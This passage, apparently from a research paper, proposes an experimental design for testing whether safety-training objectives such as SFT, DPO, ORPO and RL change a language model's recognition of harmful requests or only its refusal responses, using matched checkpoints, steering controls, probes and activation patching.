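A decisive experiment would apply every objective to the same starting model, one that follows instructions but has had no safety training. Each training request would have a preferred and a rejected response, and half the requests would be harmful. SFT would use the preferred responses, reasoning-augmented SFT would add reasoning to them, and DPO and ORPO would use the pairs. Reinforcement learning would use the same requests and reward the decisions made in the preferred responses, and a constitutional method would use principles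 that lead to those decisions. An extra SFT run that included the rejected responses, marked as bad, would show whether DPO and ORPO benefit simply from seeing more text.

Two controls would show what happens when only the response changes. One would steer the original model towards refusal only from the end of the template onwards, which can't affect how it represents the instruction. The other would train the model on refusals paired with random requests, so the data would contain nothing to learn about harm. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and save checkpoints throughout, then compare checkpoints with the same refusal rate on harmful requests. Without this matching, an objective might seem to change recognition more only because its training had gone further.

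The test set would need four groups of borderline requests, one for each combination of harmful or harmless content and alarming or calm wording. The same people should write all four, to avoid the differences between datasets that complicated Kwon's results. Every request could end with the same phrase, since the last token can distort harm scores. With 500 requests in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two models' refusal rates would be at most about 6 percentage points.

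For each model, researchers would measure harm at the end of the instruction, using both the original model's direction and a newly trained probe. They would measure the log-odds of refusal just before the response, or at the end of the reasoning if the model reasons first. They would then fit the formula with k, a and b to these measurements for a first estimate of what had changed. To test whether k had changed, they would steer along the harm direction, with random directions as controls.

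Researchers could test this further by copying the original model's middle-layer activations for the instruction into the trained model. If the trained model then lost its new refusals, the important changes would be in how earlier layers represent the instruction. If it kept them, the changes would be in how later layers use that representation. When Du and colleagues used this technique to study factual knowledge, activations from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, but activations from the trained model often failed in the base model, so the direction of copying matters.

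*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) compares SFT with a method that trains against attacks as they develop, using one 7-billion-parameter model. It combines tests of harmful compliance and over-refusal with measurements of refusal directions and causal interventions. Extending that design to the other objectives would require a separate measure of harm recognition and enough borderline requests to examine those whose responses changed. Whether training changes recognition or only the response may depend on the kind of request. A model that already recognizes a plain request for a bomb as harmful only has to learn to refuse it, while a disguised request may require recognition that the model doesn't yet have.
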